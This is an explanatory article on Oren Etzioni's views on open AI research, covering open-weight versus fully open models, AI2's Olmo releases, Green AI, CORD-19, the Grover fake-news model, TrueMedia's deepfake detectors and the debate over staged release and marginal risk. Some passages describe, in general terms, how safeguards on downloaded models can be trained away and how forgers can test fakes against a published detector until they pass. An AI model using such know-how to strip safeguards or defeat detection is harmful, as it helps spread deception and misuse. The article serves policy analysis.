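# Oren Etzioni on open AI research and open models

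## What "open" means in AI, and Etzioni's part in the debate

Oren Etzioni is a computer scientist and investor who ran the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, from its beginnings until 30 September 2022. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up AI2, which gives away much of what it makes, including its models, the data used to build them and its software. Etzioni has argued publicly for more than a decade about how dangerous AI is and what governments should do about it, and still does in a column for GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site. One question he addresses is whether companies should let strangers download the powerful AI models they build. The answer depends largely on what the download contains, and developers use the word "open" for quite different releases.

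### Weights, data and code

A language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very large calculation that takes in text and produces more text. The calculation uses adjustable numbers called weights or parameters. In August 2026, Etzioni said in *Etzioni on AI* that a "frontier" model (one of the handful of most capable models at a given moment) has hundreds of billions of weights, and that the biggest have trillions. He added that nobody can say what any single weight does.

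Training is the process that sets the weights. Quanta Magazine's *What the Most Essential Terms in AI Really Mean* (2025) describes a common procedure in which a mathematical function measures how far the model's predictions are from a set of examples, the training data. The training program then changes the model slightly to improve the predictions, and repeats the process until the model does well enough on examples that were not in the training data. For a language model, the expensive stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next word from most of the text on the internet. In post-training, people rank the model's answers and the developer adjusts the weights to make the preferred kinds of answers more likely. Training code is the software that runs all of this, from preparing the text to adjusting the weights.

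Running a trained model requires only its weights and a short program called inference code, not the data or code used to train it. A developer can therefore release a working model while keeping secret how it was made. Meta released its LLaMA model in this form on 24 February 2023, as PBS's *What's the difference between closed, open‑source and open-weight AI?* recounts, and the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, objected to the licence.

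### From closed to fully open

| | Closed model | Open weights | Fully open model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai) | Olmo (AI2) |
| Outsiders can run it | Only through the developer's service | On their own computers | On their own computers |
| Outsiders can alter it | Only as the developer allows | By further training, or by combining it with other models | Also by changing the data and training afresh |
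| Outsiders can inspect | Its answers | Its weights and inner workings | Also its data and training records |
| Outsiders can reproduce it | No | No | Yes, with enough computing power |
| Developer can monitor use | Yes | Not of downloaded copies | Not of downloaded copies |
| Developer can withdraw it | Yes | No | No |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, listed Claude Fable 5.2 among the new models of November. The model stays on computers that Anthropic controls, and a user sends it text over the internet and gets an answer back. Every request passes through the company's service, so the company can look at it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of a report in MIT Technology Review, describes how Anthropic uses automated systems to screen queries for signs of hacking or biological weapons work, and how it can shut down accounts. Anthropic can also change or retire the model, which is a problem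 for science. An outside researcher who measures a closed model's behaviour in spring may be unable to repeat the measurement in autumn because the developer has replaced the model.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026 for anyone to download and modify. Anyone who has copied the files can use the model without Z.ai. They can run it offline on confidential records, or fine-tune it, which means continuing the training on their own data. They can also train away its refusals. According to MIT Technology Review, researchers have found that retraining an open model with safeguards so that it obeys harmful requests takes surprisingly little effort. Z.ai can publish a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone delete the old one. A developer that also sells access through its own service can see how those customers use the model, but not how anyone else does. A licence may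 still forbid certain uses, but a developer can seldom enforce the ban on uses it cannot see.

Someone who has only a model's weights doesn't know what went into making it. If GLM-5.3 answers a hard chemistry question correctly, an outsider with only the weights can't be sure whether the model worked out the answer or saw the question and its solution in training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight* that open-weight models are neither transparent nor fully customisable, and that they benefit from the good reputation of open-source software while offering few of its advantages.

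With a fully open model, the chemistry question can be answered, at least in principle. AI2 publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints for its Olmo models, as AI Engineer's *Allen Institute for AI (Ai2); Interconnects.ai* notes. Checkpoints are copies of the weights saved during training. A researcher can search the data for the question, find the stage at which the model began to answer it, remove the passage and retrain the model. Retraining is expensive. Etzioni puts the cost of pre-training a large model at hundreds of millions of dollars, and Bill Hilf, who chairs AI2's board, told GeekWire in 2026 that the cost of open model research at extreme scale "is extraordinary". Few outsiders could repeat the training of the largest models even with every file, but they could still check the data at a much lower cost.

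A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over how the model is used. Publishing the data and training code as well barely changes that, since the model already cannot be recalled, but it reveals the developer's trade secrets and exposes the choice of data to critics and to anyone whose work is in it. Worries about misuse therefore apply mainly to releasing the weights. Releasing the training code adds some risk, because good code could help a hostile group build its own model, but a company that publishes weights and withholds the data will often have commercial or legal reasons for stopping there.

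Many releases don't fit fully into any one column of the table. Lambert (2026) described openness as a spectrum in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard on 22 October, and gave Nvidia's Nemotron models as the prime example because Nvidia publishes a good amount of their training data but not all. Lambert put Olmo in the open-source group alongside Pythia from EleutherAI, SmolLM from Hugging Face and the Marin project. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) adds a national model that a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers and released with its data and training code. These open-source models are exceptions. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases, and none came with the account of the training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

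### Etzioni's own definitions

Etzioni gave his definitions in the same August 2026 column, an opinionated glossary of about thirty AI terms. He writes that "open weights" means an expert can download the model and run it on a server, but doesn't get the training data or the code behind it. He reserves "open source" for models that come with "data and software that experts can use and modify". In his view, hardly any major model qualifies, and he names Olmo as a rare exception. He calls closed models "API-only", after the interface through which other programs send requests to the company's computers. He writes that users can't have the model itself and must pay for every use.

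Etzioni's categories closely match the columns of the table, except in how he defines "open weights". Lambert counts a release as open weights if anyone can download and run it, so Olmo has open weights and is also open source. Etzioni uses the term only for releases that lack the data and code. He describes open weights as "how you claim the open-source mantle without giving much away", and calls the practice "open washing". For further reading, he recommends Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026). He also passes on the term that the computer scientist James Landay prefers for weights without data or code, "open distribution".

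Etzioni's judgement that open weights give little away holds better for some recipients than for others. It is fair for a scientist who wants to know why a model behaves as it does, though a little strong, because access to the weights still permits experiments on the model's inner workings that no closed service allows. It fits businesses less well. MIT Technology Review found that they favour open models because they can run them locally, retrain them and usually pay less, none of which requires the training data. Anyone concerned mainly with misuse would say that a developer who publishes weights has given away nearly everything that matters, namely the ability to monitor how the model is used and to stop misuse. In the glossary, Etzioni objects to a label and does not say whether developers should release their weights.

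### Career and interests

Etzioni, now professor emeritus at the University of Washington, was AI2's founding chief executive from 2013 to late 2022, according to the Allen School's *Oren Etzioni, Professor Emeritus*. AI2's *Oren Etzioni*, an undated biography, gives his last day in that role as 30 September 2022 and lists him as an adviser and board member from then on. GeekWire still introduced him as a board member at the end of 2023, in *NY Times vs. Microsoft, plus Oren Etzioni on AI*. He has probably left the board since, because he is not among the seven people in AI2's *Board of Directors*, and no entry in AI2's *About us*, a later list, fits him. Neither list is dated, and no announcement of his departure has turned up. It is also unclear whether he still advises the institute.

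After Etzioni stepped down as head of AI2, Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, filled in until Ali Farhadi took over in July 2023. Clark returned as interim chief executive when Farhadi left in 2026. AI2's statements about openness in those years represent the position of Clark, Farhadi and the board, and don't show what Etzioni thinks.

His other roles are mostly in business. He has been a venture partner at Madrona, a Seattle venture capital firm, since 2000. He is also technical director of the AI2 Incubator, which began as a unit of the institute and backs young AI companies. He founded the nonprofit TrueMedia.org to help newsrooms and fact-checkers detect political deepfakes before the 2024 elections, and it gives him no evident financial stake in either kind of model. The GeekWire column was still running in late October 2026, when Etzioni (2026) wrote about AI-generated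 campaign advertisements in *Etzioni on AI*.

Madrona and the Incubator give him a commercial interest in AI, but that interest doesn't clearly point towards open or closed models. A startup that builds its product on somebody else's model benefits from cheap open weights, while one that sells access to its own model has reason to keep the weights private. An investor in young AI companies may well own stakes in both kinds.

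Vercept, the company in which his stake is best documented, built its product on a proprietary model, according to GeekWire's *Anthropic acquires Vercept in early exit*. He co-founded Vercept with former AI2 researchers in 2024 and was an early investor, and the AI2 Incubator was its first institutional backer. The product, Vy, was an AI agent that read a user's screen, found the buttons and carried out tasks. Vercept raised $16 million in January 2025 at a valuation of $67 million. It sold itself to Anthropic thirteen months later, on 25 February 2026 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic acquires AI startup Vercept to enhance Claude's computer use features* (2026). Vy's users had thirty days before the service closed, a common example of how a company can withdraw a closed product.

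Etzioni called the outcome "sad". He told GeekWire that he was pleased with "a positive return" but disappointed that a company with so much traction was "basically throwing in the towel". So he has made money from a closed model, through a sale to one of the leading closed developers. The companies did not disclose the terms, and it is not known whether he took payment in Anthropic shares. If he did and has kept them, he has a direct stake in the success of closed models. His long attachment to AI2 also gives him a reason to favor open models, particularly Olmo, which he singles out for praise.

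### Doubts about superintelligence

Etzioni has long doubted that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, threatens humanity. In a 2017 remark on his personal University of Washington site, he said that both optimists and alarmists, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, lacked data and relied on "wild extrapolations". He added that superhuman play at the board game Go did not amount to human ability across many tasks. In early 2026 he still described AI agents to GeekWire as "power tools, but still tools working on our behalf".

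One support for Etzioni's 2017 argument has weakened, as he has acknowledged. At the end of 2023 he told GeekWire's podcast that the biggest surprise had been the arrival of general tools, whereas earlier systems had been narrow and each new application had meant starting again. In 2016 he surveyed AI researchers to rebut Bostrom's account of when human-level AI might come. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* objected to this method, saying he had not addressed the explanation that gave Bostrom's book its influence. He later accepted that evidence could change his mind. According to a reader's summary, *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he proposed warning signs in a 2020 article that would precede human-level AI, including fully self-driving cars and AI doctors.

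The doubt matters for open models because released weights cannot be recalled. People who expect a coming model to slip out of human control have to count every downloadable copy as a possible catastrophe, while those who see AI as a power tool ask who will use it, what they will use it for, and whether they could have done the same without it.

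## The case for open science and AI2's practice

Etzioni's doubts about superintelligence give him one less reason to keep models closed, but they don't justify releasing models openly. He and AI2 favor openness because they think it is good for science. They argue that science advances when researchers can check and reuse one another's results, that nobody can fully check a model without its data and code, and that research only rich companies can afford excludes most scientists.

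### Who argues what

The premises about reuse and cost both appear in *Green AI* (2019), a position paper that Etzioni wrote with Roy Schwartz, Jesse Dodge and Noah Smith while he ran AI2. The four complained that researchers seldom report all the experiments behind a result, so others can't tell how much effort it would take to reproduce or extend it. They also wanted "any inspired undergraduate with a laptop" to be able to write papers that a leading conference might accept. Nothing in the paper separates Etzioni's contribution from the others'.

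AI2 makes its fullest case for releasing data and code in *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), published almost four years after Etzioni stepped down as CEO. AI2 argues that researchers who see only a model's answers have to take much on the developer's word, but that with the data, code, checkpoints and training records they can reproduce results and test safety claims themselves. Etzioni's definition of open source is consistent with this argument, but there he is only saying what the term means.

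As evidence, AI2 points to outsiders who have used its Olmo models. Researchers at Arb Research and several universities searched Olmo 3's training data for benchmark questions, which developers use to compare models. They found that paraphrased copies of the questions can make a model's improvement look larger than it is. They needed the data to find the copies, and they also used the checkpoints.

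AI2 calls full openness "essential" to every study on its list, which is probably too strong. For example, researchers at Northeastern and Johns Hopkins studied demographic bias in clinical uses of AI partly by using Olmo's internal representations (the numbers a model computes as it processes text), which are available in any open-weight model.

Open weights alone serve many researchers well. In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) lists five benefits of open models for research: stable experiments, reproducibility, avoiding contaminated tests, cheap customisation and the study of a model's inner workings. Only avoiding contaminated tests clearly depends on the training data. Atkinson was AI2's in-house counsel from June 2023 to January 2025 and is otherwise a critic of the movement.

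### Semantic Scholar and the coronavirus papers

Under Etzioni, AI2 gave away scientific literature in a form that computers could use. It runs Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers, and in 2020 its researchers described S2ORC, an open corpus of papers whose full text is in a standard format. The S2ORC software converts PDFs, which are made for human readers, into structured files in which a program can find the paragraphs, section headings and references.

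AI2 put these tools to urgent use during the pandemic. On 16 March 2020 it released CORD-19, a free collection of papers on COVID-19 and earlier coronaviruses, with partners including the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the National Library of Medicine and Microsoft Research. Lo, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2020), including Etzioni, explain in *CORD-19* how they built it. They searched several archives for terms such as "COVID-19" and "SARS-CoV" and processed the results through Semantic Scholar. To reduce duplicates, they merged entries that shared an identifier unless another identifier conflicted, because they preferred keeping a few duplicates to losing a paper.

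The first version held 28,000 papers. By mid-June 2020 there were more than 140,000, and AI2 was updating the collection daily. It had passed a million by its last update in June 2022, according to *An Information Retrieval and Extraction Tool for Covid-19 Related Papers* (2024).

Copyright limited what AI2 could release. Some publishers let people read a paper but forbid republishing it, either entirely or for commercial purposes. AI2 therefore included the full text only when it had the document and an open-access licence covered it. In June 2020, that was about half the collection. For the rest, it supplied the bibliographic details. When it had two copies of a paper, it favoured the one with the more permissive licence. It also gave users the licence information.

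People downloaded CORD-19 more than 200,000 times in its first three months. Clinical researchers used it for systematic reviews of symptoms, death rates and existing drugs that might treat the virus. Programmers built dozens of search tools on it, including one that let a doctor ask whether hypertension makes COVID-19 more dangerous and returned the relevant papers with the supporting passages. The company Deepset trained a language model on the collection and released the weights. Lo and colleagues wrote too early to say whether any of this improved treatment, but these uses are good evidence that outsiders will use open data in ways its publisher never planned. They are weaker evidence about releasing models, because a library of published papers gives a malicious user little that they could not already get.

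### Green AI

Reuse is also central to Etzioni's argument about cost. By 2019 the computing power behind the leading deep-learning models had grown about 300,000-fold in six years. Schwartz and colleagues used the name "Red AI" for research that relies on massive computation to get better results, and "Green AI" for research that gets new results without increasing computation, and ideally while reducing it. They sampled 60 papers from three leading conferences and found that most aimed at accuracy, from 75% of the papers at one conference to 90% at another. At two of the three, far fewer papers aimed at efficiency. A 2025 literature review with the same main title as their paper, *Green AI* (2025), describes their definition of Green AI as widely cited.

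They summed up the cost of a result in one relation:

Cost(R) ∝ E × D × H

R is the result, and ∝ means "is proportional to". E is the cost of processing one example, D is the number of training examples, and H is the number of trial runs with different settings. Doubling E, D or H doubles the total cost. The paper calls this a simplification, since some settings cost more to try than others.

Olmicro, a set of five small language models that AI2 released on 30 November 2026, provides figures to try it with. According to AI2's *Introducing Olmicro*, the smallest model has 275 million weights and takes about a day to pre-train on one machine with eight Nvidia chips. The largest has 2.7 billion weights. For a language model, an "example" can be a token, which is a word or part of a word.

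- E: the largest model has about 10 times as many weights, and the work per token grows roughly in step.
- D: it learns from 5.07 trillion tokens in pre-training, against 423 billion for the smallest, or 12 times as many.
- E × D: one run should therefore cost roughly 120 times as much. In practice the large model takes about a week on 16 machines, which is 112 machine-days against one.
- H: suppose a team wants to try 20 different settings. That takes 20 machine-days with the small model and 2,240 with the large one.

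A university laboratory with a single machine could finish the small trials in three weeks, but the large ones would take six years. Small trials help only if their results carry over to bigger models, and in this case they did. AI2 fitted a trend line to the four smaller Olmicro models and predicted the largest one's average benchmark score to within 0.3 points. The largest Olmicro is still tiny compared with a frontier model with hundreds of billions of weights, so the result is weak evidence about whether abilities at that scale are predictable too.

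Schwartz and colleagues also argued that adding computation brings smaller and smaller improvements. In image recognition, moving from one well-known model to its successor took almost 35% more computation and improved accuracy by half a percentage point. They asked researchers to publish the number of arithmetic operations behind each result, a measure that doesn't depend on the hardware, and asked conferences to give credit for efficiency. They did not want to stop expensive research, which they said had made valuable contributions.

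They call the public release of trained models "a green success" and encourage organisations to keep releasing them so that others need not pay to train their own. As a co-author, Etzioni directly endorsed releasing weights here, but only on grounds of cost. At the time, a large language model had about 1.5 billion weights, fewer than the biggest Olmicro. Grover, AI2's model of that size, cost an estimated $25,000 to train.

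The saving is real only when the person downloading a model would otherwise have trained one. AI2 counts more than 50 million downloads of its models and datasets since spring 2024, according to AI Engineer, and very few of those can have replaced a training run. Many will have led to extra computation, as people tried out models they could never have built. Atkinson goes further and argues that open developers do the same kinds of environmental harm as closed ones.

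*Green AI* (2019) used the cost of training as a reason to publish trained models. AI2 extended the argument to trial runs in *Open by design* (2026), which estimated that exploratory work can take up 82% of a training effort. At that rate, a project costs more than five times as much as its final training run. Publishing the weights saves other laboratories only the cost of that final run. Good records of the experiments, including those that failed, could save them part of the remaining cost, which is a reason to publish everything and not only the trained models.

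### AI2's models since 2022

AI2's best-known language models came out after Etzioni stepped down. The Tülu series began in June 2023, according to doc.surf's *Allen Institute for AI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article. For Tülu, AI2 took models that other companies had pre-trained, such as Meta's Llama, and did the post-training in public. Outsiders could study how AI2 had taught the model to follow instructions, but not the data Meta had used to pre-train Llama. AI2 pre-trains Olmo itself, so it can publish that stage too.

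Farhadi, who led AI2 through most of this work, made a stronger claim for openness than *Green AI* had. He told the Associated Press that the "closed nature" of most AI research hinders innovation (O'Brien, 2025). When the Chinese company DeepSeek startled the industry with a strong, cheap model in early 2025, he called it "a proof point that open source will win" (GeekWire, *Open source will win*). DeepSeek had published the model's weights and described its methods but had not released its training data, so the model was not open source by Etzioni's definition.

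AI2 itself has released more. In *Olmo 3*, the announcement of its main 2025 models, AI2 promises the whole "model flow", meaning every stage, dataset and checkpoint that went into them. The family has a base model and versions for reasoning, chat and research on reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. In December 2025 AI2 added Olmo 3.1, after running the reasoning model's reinforcement learning for another 21 days.

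| Release | Date | Weights in the model | What AI2 published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 and 3.1 | November and December 2025 | 7 billion and 32 billion | Weights, data, code and checkpoints |
| AstaBrief | October 2026 | 8 billion | Weights |
| Olmicro | 30 November 2026 | 275 million to 2.7 billion | Weights, data, code, evaluation results and 1,707 checkpoints |
| DR Tulu 2 | 1 December 2026 | 4 billion | Weights, data and code |

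DR Tulu 2 is an agent that searches for sources and writes research reports, and AI2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2* describes it as fully open. AstaBrief, which writes scientific reports with citations, is harder to classify because AI2 headlined its release "Open-sourcing AstaBrief" but then described it as an "open-weights model".

None of these is among the strongest models of 2026, which are closed. AI2 compares Olmo 3 with other models of its size, and even there it claims only to be narrowing the gap to the best open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen 3, while training on about a sixth as many tokens. This limits what open science can find out. Researchers can trace a fault in Olmo to its source, but they can't use Olmo to study a fault that appears only in much larger models. Nathan Lambert, who used to work at AI2, told Turing Post that open models will nonetheless be "the engine for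 the next ten years of AI research", because they allow a kind of exploration that companies can't support. That seems right for the study of how models learn, which doesn't require the best model, but studying Olmo is a poor way to judge whether a particular frontier model is safe.

Publishing the data also raises legal problems. Atkinson, who uses AI2 as a main example, argues that copyright infringement and breach of contract are still wrong when the result is free. AI2 could check the licence of each paper in CORD-19, but text gathered from across the web rarely comes with such clear permission. Atkinson would exempt genuine research from some of the rules, but only for nonprofits that limit their releases to verified researchers and non-commercial use. AI2 would not qualify because it lets anyone download Olmo 3.

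### Paying for it

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of what a fully open model costs. Training the original 32-billion-weight reasoning model took about 56 days, from the start to the final evaluation, on 1,024 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 1.4 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. The figure leaves out salaries, earlier experiments and the artificial training text that AI2 generated on Frontier, a US government supercomputer. Generating that text took about 4.9 million hours on a different type of chip, according to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026).

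Even so, Olmo 3 cost a small fraction of the hundreds of millions of dollars that Etzioni says it takes to pre-train a large model. AI2 has sought government help with the difference. In March 2025 it urged the White House to fund an open ecosystem across several kinds of institution (AI2, 2025). In August it won $152 million over five years to build open models for science, with $77 million coming from Nvidia and the rest from the National Science Foundation. GeekWire reports that the project's computers, near Austin, Texas, came into use in May 2026. The award is large for an academic project, but the full five years of funding would not cover one training run at the cost Etzioni gives.

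Hilf, the board chair, told GeekWire in March 2026 that AI2 had to consider whether trying to keep pace was the best use of charitable money. Farhadi was leaving because he wanted to work on the largest models. He soon joined the superintelligence team at Microsoft, which competes with OpenAI and Google. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, those who went with him included Ranjay Krishna and Hanna Hajishirzi, who co-led Olmo, AI2's family of open models.

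In the same article, GeekWire reported a change at AI2's main funder, the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation created under Paul Allen's instructions. Unnamed sources said the fund would stop giving AI2 a general annual grant and would instead consider individual proposals, preferring practical applications over building open models. A spokesperson for the fund replied that AI2's mission was unchanged and that the fund was still working out its strategy. AI2's programmes for 2026 were already funded.

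Clark, the interim chief executive, said in May that AI2 remained committed to open models and long-term research alongside its applied work. Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, has returned to lead its research. Some of the newer money is for applications. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reports a grant of about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud computing credits, to turn a Google weather model into a tool for projecting the climate up to 50 years ahead. AI2 also plans to release the tool's training code.

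## Misuse and the decision to release

AI2 has not always released all its work immediately. In 2019, while Etzioni ran the institute, its researchers helped build Grover, a language model that wrote fake news, and withheld the strongest version from the general public. Grover appeared three months after OpenAI declined to publish the full version of a similar model for fear of misuse.

### GPT-2 and Grover

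OpenAI announced its model GPT-2 in February 2019 and at first published only a version 8% of the full size. In May it adopted a policy of staged release, publishing smaller or weaker versions first and larger ones later while watching for misuse. It next released a version about a quarter of the full size, then one half the full size in August, and the whole model, with 1.5 billion weights, in November.

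Grover came from a team at the University of Washington and AI2 that included Farhadi but not Etzioni. According to *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019), the team collected 120 gigabytes of articles from 5,000 news sites and divided each article into its website, date, authors, headline and body. During training they varied which parts came first, so that the model learned to write any part from the others. A user could name a newspaper, type "Link Found Between Vaccines and Autism" as the headline and get an article in that paper's style. Paid raters gave human-written propaganda 2.19 out of 3 for trustworthiness and Grover's rewritten versions 2.42. Grover's imitations of reputable news scored lower than real articles.

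The team then trained Grover as a detector on 5,000 real articles and 5,000 that Grover had generated, and tested it on 8,000 more, half of them fake. They trained and tested other language models the same way, including GPT-2 and Google's BERT. The largest version of Grover generated all the fakes in these results.

| Detector | Weights | Correct | Errors per 100 articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover, largest | 1.5 billion | 91.6% | 8 |
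| Grover, middle size | 355 million | 79.5% | 21 |
| GPT-2 | 355 million | 70.1% | 30 |
| BERT | 340 million | 68.0% | 32 |

In the paper's abstract, Grover's accuracy is 92% and the best rival's is 73%, but the detailed results list the rival at 70.1%. The comparison also favors Grover because the version that scored 92% had four times as many weights as any rival. At equal size, Grover was about 79% accurate and GPT-2 about 70%, so more than half of Grover's lead came from size.

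Grover's remaining advantage comes from how a generator picks words. At each step, the generator chooses only among the most likely words, such as those that together make up 96% of the probability. If a human writer picks a word outside that set 4% of the time, the chance of writing 100 words without doing so is 0.96^100, or about 1.7%. A long text with no unlikely words is therefore suspicious, but identifying unlikely words requires a detector that ranks words much as the generator does.

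Zellers and colleagues concluded that defenders also need the generator, and that keeping generators private would leave little recourse against an attacker who had one. They argued that an attacker would not need their generator, Grover, because the team had spent only $25,000 on training and $10,000 on collecting the data.

Zellers and colleagues' own results support a weaker conclusion, that defenders may need a good generator but not necessarily the attacker's. Grover's detector also caught 96% of articles by the largest GPT-2, although it had trained only on Grover's. The 92% accuracy is also less useful than it sounds. If 100 of every 10,000 articles were fake and the detector erred equally often on both kinds, it would catch 92 fakes and wrongly flag about 800 genuine articles. For this reason, the researchers wanted people to check the flagged articles.

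### Grover's release and Etzioni's verdict

The team published Grover's code and the weights of the smaller versions. It gave the largest version only to researchers who applied, and more than 30 teams received it. Rowan Zellers, then a doctoral student, defended the decision in *Why We Released Grover*, published in The Gradient. He argued that Grover was not yet good enough to do serious damage, that a determined adversary would train something bigger, and that research on defences required the weights. Yet he called the vetting "far from ideal", because it took time and his team had made up the rules on its own. He wanted the research community to agree on rules, perhaps by letting reviewers vote on whether to release a model.

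Etzioni commented on OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (August 2019). He applauded the "intent to design a thoughtful, gradual release process" but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". He therefore didn't oppose holding a model back temporarily, which AI2 was doing itself. He didn't say there what would justify withholding a model permanently, and no fuller statement by him on GPT-2 has been found.

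Later events mostly supported his doubt about the fanfare. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that several outsiders reproduced GPT-2 in whole or in part during 2019, one of them openly defying OpenAI. When the full model came out, OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". But OpenAI admitted it could not know of every threat, and researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

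GPT-2 and Grover are outdated, and Grover's 92% accuracy is no guide to spotting text from today's far stronger models. OpenAI predicted in 2019 that larger models would make detection harder. No comparable test of 2026 models has been found. Recent evidence on pictures and video is discouraging. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites one set of deceptive images on which the best detectors do little better than chance, and another test in which changing the image quality alone defeats most open-source detectors.

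### Regulating uses

In The New York Times in September 2017, Etzioni proposed addressing misuse by regulating what people do with AI and leaving research alone. A month later, in his lecture *Is Artificial Intelligence Good or Evil?* at the Stevens Institute of Technology (Etzioni, 2017), he explained that AI research moves fast and has no clear boundary with the rest of computing, whereas a regulator can inspect a car or a toy. He also thought that slowing American research would give China the lead.

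The fullest version came out in December 2018 as Communications of the ACM's *Should AI Technology Be Regulated?*, in which he offered five rules for existing agencies to apply:

- Nobody should build AI weapons.
- The owner, operator or builder of an AI system answers for what it does, under the laws that already apply to people.
- An AI system must disclose that it is not human.
- It must not keep or pass on confidential information without the source's approval.
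- It must not increase existing bias.

Etzioni made two more proposals in articles published in 2019. In Harvard Business Review, he suggested responding to AI-based forgery with authentication, which means giving genuine material a mark of origin that others can check. In Wired, he called for automatic audits of high-stakes AI decisions.

Authentication has an advantage over detection when anyone can download a generator, because it doesn't depend on recognising fakes. The disclosure rule works less well, because someone who runs a downloaded model can leave the label off, and the authorities then have to find out who did it.

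The scheme also leaves the status of a release unclear. Publishing Grover was research, and using it to smear a candidate would be an application, but publishing it makes the smear easier. Etzioni's rule on responsibility could apply to the builder as well as the user, yet he did not say whether a developer should be responsible for a model that a stranger has altered. In the same lecture he wanted an "impregnable 'Off' switch" on any AI system. He was thinking of a machine that disobeys its operator. The operator of a downloaded model can still switch it off, but nobody else can if the operator is the one misusing it.

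### TrueMedia.org

In 2024 Etzioni himself had to decide how much to publish when forgers might read it. He told Marketplace's *Deepfake detectors promise to tell truth from AI-generated fiction. Do they work?* (2024) that he founded TrueMedia.org because he was "terrified" about the coming American election. Journalists could submit a suspect picture, video or recording for free. The service ran it through about ten detection models, some its own and some from commercial partners, and gave a verdict within a minute or two. It opened to the press in April and to the public in September.

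Etzioni put TrueMedia's accuracy at well above 90% on material that users had found online, but stressed that it made mistakes. Separate tests of individual detectors gave worse results. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which Etzioni co-wrote, tested detectors on 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, mostly from TrueMedia's users and from posts on X. Each detector's score was the chance that it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine item, so a perfect detector would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. Open-source detectors that had scored close to 1 on academic collections scored at most 0.58 on this one.

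Commercial detectors did better, but none reached 90% accuracy. TrueMedia pooled many models, so its combined verdict may have been more accurate than any single model's, but Etzioni gave his figure only weeks after the launch. The collection was also harder to classify than a random sample of the internet, since people tended to submit what they couldn't judge by eye.

By the time TrueMedia.org closed in January 2025, it had analysed more than 60,000 items. Etzioni conceded in GeekWire's *TrueMedia.org plans to shutter and open-source its AI deepfake detector* that the "tsunami of disinformation" he had feared never came. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes* gives one reason the fakes that did appear mattered less than he expected. Half of the uses of AI it examined were not deceptive, and people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

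In early 2026 Etzioni told GeekWire that "the last war, which was 2024, we won", and warned that thousands of AI agents might next flood small local races with fakes. He gives the defenders too much credit by saying they won, because if the attack never came in 2024, that year was a poor test of whether detection works.

TrueMedia at first withheld its code, technical details and training data. In ZDNET's *More political deepfakes exist than you think, according to this AI expert*, from June 2024, Etzioni explained that this was because it worked in "an adversarial landscape". He accepted that outsiders could fairly ask why they should trust labels they could not check, and promised to disclose more in time. On 27 January 2025, after the service had closed, *Open source release* (2025) announced that the detectors and the website's code were available to anyone, including for commercial use.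 Researchers had to request the trained weights separately and explain what they wanted them for, and TrueMedia gave them only to users it had verified.

Publishing a detector helps forgers. Someone who has a copy can test a fake against it, adjust the fake and try again until it passes, without anyone noticing. OpenAI acknowledged this when it published its detector for GPT-2. A free public website offers some of the same help, but more slowly, and its owner can see who keeps submitting variations of one video. There is no known evidence that forgers used TrueMedia's code. Etzioni kept the risk low by waiting to release it until the service no longer had users to protect. The vetting for the weights resembles how the largest Grover model was handled. In both cases he was more cautious than a general rule of openness would require.

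### AI2's licence experiment

After Etzioni's time as chief executive, AI2 tried to limit misuse by contract. Its 2023 ImpACT licences based the permitted uses of a model or dataset on how risky AI2 judged it to be. In August 2023 AI2 released Dolma, the text collection used to train the first Olmo model, as "medium risk". Users had to supply contact details and accept the licence conditions, according to the technology news site The Decoder.

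The arrangement lasted eight months. AI2's *Making a switch* (2024) explains that researchers had found unexpected uses for Dolma, such as working out what data closed models had trained on, and that these called for a more flexible licence. Under the new one, anyone may copy, alter and redistribute the collection if they credit the source. AI2 said it made the change for researchers' convenience. It did not argue that the danger had fallen or that the old terms had failed to prevent harm, but pointed to its efforts to remove personal information and hateful content before release. Such filtering still has an effect when a user ignores the licence. No comment by Etzioni on the licences has turned up.

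### Marginal risk and its limits

The main objection to releasing weights remains that nobody can recall them or stop users from training the safeguards away. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, accept this but argue that it doesn't settle how much harm a release does. They ask about marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models or older tools such as web search. If a forger can get the same result elsewhere with the same effort, keeping the weights private doesn't protect anyone from the forgery.

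OpenAI had reasoned in much this way about GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell asked people how credible they found its output, and the average was 6.72 out of 10 for the half-size model and 6.91 for the full one. OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to publish the full version. But the quarter-size model had scored 6.07, so the last two steps together added 0.84 points, over four times as much as the final step alone. One weakness of this method is that a developer that compares each release only with the previous one can judge every step harmless even as the increases add up.

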